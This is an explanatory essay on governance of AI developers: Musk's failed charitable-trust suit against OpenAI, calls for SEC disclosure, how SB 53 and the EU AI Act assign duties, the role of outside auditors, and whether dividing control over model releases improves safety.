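Elon Musk's case against OpenAI raised the question of whether a donor can hold a charity to its purpose when the attorney general won't help. Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, and in August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in federal court. He mainly claimed, according to the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* on FindLaw, that he gave the money on condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and keep its technology open. He argued that this created a charitable trust, which the defendants breached by turning OpenAI into a closed, profit-seeking business. He also claimed that they had unjustly enriched themselves and that Microsoft had helped them.

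Musk first had to show that he was entitled to sue. Section 5233 of California's Corporations Code lets the attorney general sue over self-dealing by a charity's directors. If the attorney general is joined in the case, the charity or one of its members, directors or officers can also sue, as can a "relator", a private person whom the attorney general allows to sue on the state's behalf. Neither Musk nor Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who had joined the suit, fell into any of these groups. In *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California therefore dismissed their self-dealing claim. Section 5233 applies to deals that the charity itself makes, so it may not cover OpenAI Group's contracts with companies in which Altman has invested.

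Musk and Zilis had asked California's attorney general to make them relators. The office refused in April 2025, saying it did not see how the suit served the public interest, according to Reuters' *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025). In its letter, quoted in MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025), the office added that Musk apparently "seeks the charitable assets for his own use". Two months earlier, he had offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets on behalf of a group of buyers. The office declined to reconsider in June, according to MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025).

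The charitable trust claim survived because California lets some donors sue to enforce such trusts. Until 1964 only the attorney general could do so. That year the state's supreme court allowed others with a special interest, such as trustees, to sue as well, partly because it was impractical to leave all enforcement to one office. In 2005 an appeals court let a donor sue over a surgery professorship it had funded at the University of California, Los Angeles. Gonzalez Rogers concluded from these and other authorities that Musk could sue over conditions he had placed on his gifts, even though he had made them through intermediary funds. A gift for a charity's general purposes creates no trust, so most donors could not sue on this basis.

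The two sides disagreed about whether Musk had attached conditions to his money. No signed document set any out, so he relied on emails. In September 2017 he threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless the other founders committed to staying, and Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" That November, Brockman wrote in his private notes that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him". OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that the money had come without conditions, according to Michigan Public (2026). Musk had also once suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which doesn't fit well with a firm condition that it stay a nonprofit. In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers called his chance of proving the trust "a toss-up", and in January 2026 she sent the claim to trial. Musk dropped his fraud claims days before the trial began, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman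 et al*.

Michigan Public reported that if Musk had won, the court could have ordered OpenAI and Microsoft to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion. He also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit business. Such an order would have changed control of OpenAI more than anything its shareholders can do.

The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. On May 18, 2026, a nine-person jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims the same day, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The claim against Microsoft failed too.

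Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, so he had to show that he neither knew nor should have known of the breach before August 2021. Daily Journal reported that Musk dated the breach, or at least his awareness of it, to Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. OpenAI pointed out that it had set up its for-profit arm in 2019. In September 2020, also before the cutoff, Musk had written publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

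The jurors answered only questions about timing, according to The Decoder (2026), so the trial did not settle whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust. Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, according to Fortune (2026). Appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact, and when Musk should have known of the alleged breach is largely a question of fact.

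Time limits make it hard for donors to challenge a charity that changes gradually. A donor who sues early may have little harm to point to, but waiting for proof may mean missing the deadline. California gives its attorney general ten years to enforce a charitable trust, so the state could challenge the 2019 transfer of OpenAI's technology and staff until about 2029. But an attorney general who accepted the 2025 restructuring on conditions is unlikely to challenge the steps that led to it.

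### The demand for fuller disclosure

At the trial, Brockman put the value of his OpenAI shares at about $30 billion, according to AP. No rule had required the company to publish that figure. Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well such companies are governed because they are required to disclose so little.

A share sale would require OpenAI to publish more. In July 2026 EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic organizations, asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in a letter to make OpenAI disclose each governance risk and what it could cost investors in the planned sale. Bracy and Aguilar, who belong to the coalition, argued that the SEC should pause the sale or attach conditions to it until OpenAI makes these disclosures. They expect many buyers to be surprised that a charity controls the company. They also object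 that OpenAI Group's charter does not define the "safety and security decisions" over which the Foundation has authority.

The SEC checks whether a company has told investors what they need to know, not whether its structure is good for the public. Going through the SEC could therefore get the coalition a clearer description of the Foundation's power, but it would not make the Foundation stronger. A clearer description would still be useful, since Anthropic published its trust agreement and founders' agreement only when it registered its share sale. Bracy and Aguilar worry that the SEC will require less disclosure, because it has proposed lighter rules for large offerings. OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027, which gives the coalition more time to make its case.

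### Whom AI laws address

The main AI safety laws in California and the European Union put duties on the company itself rather than on whoever controls it. California's SB 53 applies to the "developer" that trains an advanced model. The EU AI Act applies to the "provider" that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.

| | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
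| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers of the largest models that, with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in annual revenue | Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
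| Who enforces them | California's attorney general | The European Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

OpenAI's Foundation, Anthropic's Trust and the co-founders' company neither train models nor sell them. SB 53 counts a controlling parent's revenue when determining whether a developer is large, but it doesn't impose the developer's duties on the parent. If the Foundation's committee approved a model despite clear warnings, a regulator could fine OpenAI's business but not the Foundation.

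The people who made the decision might barely notice such a fine. At Anthropic's annualized revenue of $68 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be about $2 billion. The co-founders own about 10% of the company, so together they would bear roughly $200 million of that, and the Trust would bear nothing.

Still, there are good reasons to regulate the company. A regulator doesn't have to prove who was in charge, which can take years. Whoever controls an AI developer has to act through it, so a rule that binds the company limits every possible controller. The European Commission can restrict a model's access to the market, which would stop the release no matter who had approved it.

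Company-level duties work less well for getting information to a separate overseer. SB 53 requires large developers to let certain employees report dangers anonymously, and to share those reports with their own officers and directors every quarter. Anthropic's trustees are not directors, and neither are Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano at OpenAI Group. The restructuring agreements entitle Kolter to the same information as the company's directors, but SB 53 gives him no such right. The EU's voluntary code of practice is more flexible because it asks companies to assign oversight of systemic risks to their supervisory board or another suitable independent body, which could include a committee like OpenAI's.

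Pollution law shows how a court might hold a controller liable. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the US Supreme Court held that a parent company is not liable for a subsidiary's polluting plant merely because it controls the subsidiary, but is liable if it ran the plant's polluting operations itself. The court presumed that people with posts at both companies were acting for the subsidiary when they ran its business. But it thought the parent might be liable because one of its employees, who held no post at the subsidiary, had worked on the plant's environmental problems.

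On that reasoning, a court would usually attribute a safety decision by OpenAI's nine shared directors to the company, but an order from Kolter would look like the Foundation's own act. Neither AI law has a rule like the one in *Bestfoods*. If lawmakers added one, they would need to avoid discouraging overseers from stepping in.

### Safety teams and outside auditors

On December 3, 2026, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had made voluntary commitments to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies may therefore have to choose their auditors before they know the standards.

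The auditors' effect on control depends on who hires them and who reads their findings. Managers can avoid criticism if they are able to replace a critical auditor. After Enron collapsed, Congress required listed companies to put a committee of independent directors in charge of their financial auditors. An AI auditor who reported only to Altman would not help the Safety and Security Committee unless Altman passed on the findings. Anthropic already partly addresses this problem by having its trustees approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports.

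### One controller or several

Alexander Hamilton argued against divided control in *Federalist No. 70* (1788). Defending a single president, he wrote that sharing executive power among several people tends to "conceal faults and destroy responsibility". If an Anthropic model caused a disaster, managers could say that the board had not objected, directors that nobody had asked them, trustees that they had no power to stop the release, and founders that they do not elect most of the board. All of these excuses might be true, whereas at Meta the blame would clearly fall on Zuckerberg, who controls the company.

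Clear authority also helps in an emergency. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests days before the attack on Hugging Face, when its staff apparently did not know who could stop a run or approve restarting it.

But identifying the person responsible doesn't help much if nobody can remove them. The president Hamilton described faced elections and impeachment, while Zuckerberg can outvote all of Meta's other shareholders. Punishment may also do little good after a catastrophe. Altman testified that OpenAI's founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", however good that person's intentions. Musk had made nearly the same point in a 2016 email. Each man later accused the other of seeking too much control of OpenAI, which is a reason to want a safeguard that works no matter who gains control.

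Whether dividing control makes a company safer depends on what the bodies have to agree on. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), by the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, compares such arrangements. Suppose a company has two bodies that review models and judge independently, and each recognizes 70% of the dangerous models and wrongly objects to 10% of the safe ones. The results would be as follows.

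| Rule | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One body decides | 70% | 10% |
| Either of two bodies can stop a release | 91% | 19% |
| Both bodies must agree to stop a release | 49% | 1% |

Having two bodies oversee releases is safer than having one if either can stop a release alone, but more dangerous if both must agree to stop it. Anthropic's current arrangement is closer to the second case, because the trustees need the board's cooperation.

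Hamilton's supporters could reply that real bodies don't judge independently. If two boards share most of their members, the second adds little. Each body may also check less carefully because it expects the other to find any problem. If each recognized only 45% of dangerous models, together they would stop about 70%, no more than one careful body would, and would still hold up more of the safe ones.

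A company can meet much of Hamilton's objection by making one named person responsible for each release and giving a separate body the right to stop it. If that body must also record its reasons whenever it reviews a release, outsiders can later tell whether it failed to act or never received the evidence. OpenAI already has the responsible person and the separate body, but that body, the Foundation's committee, has not published a record of its reasons.
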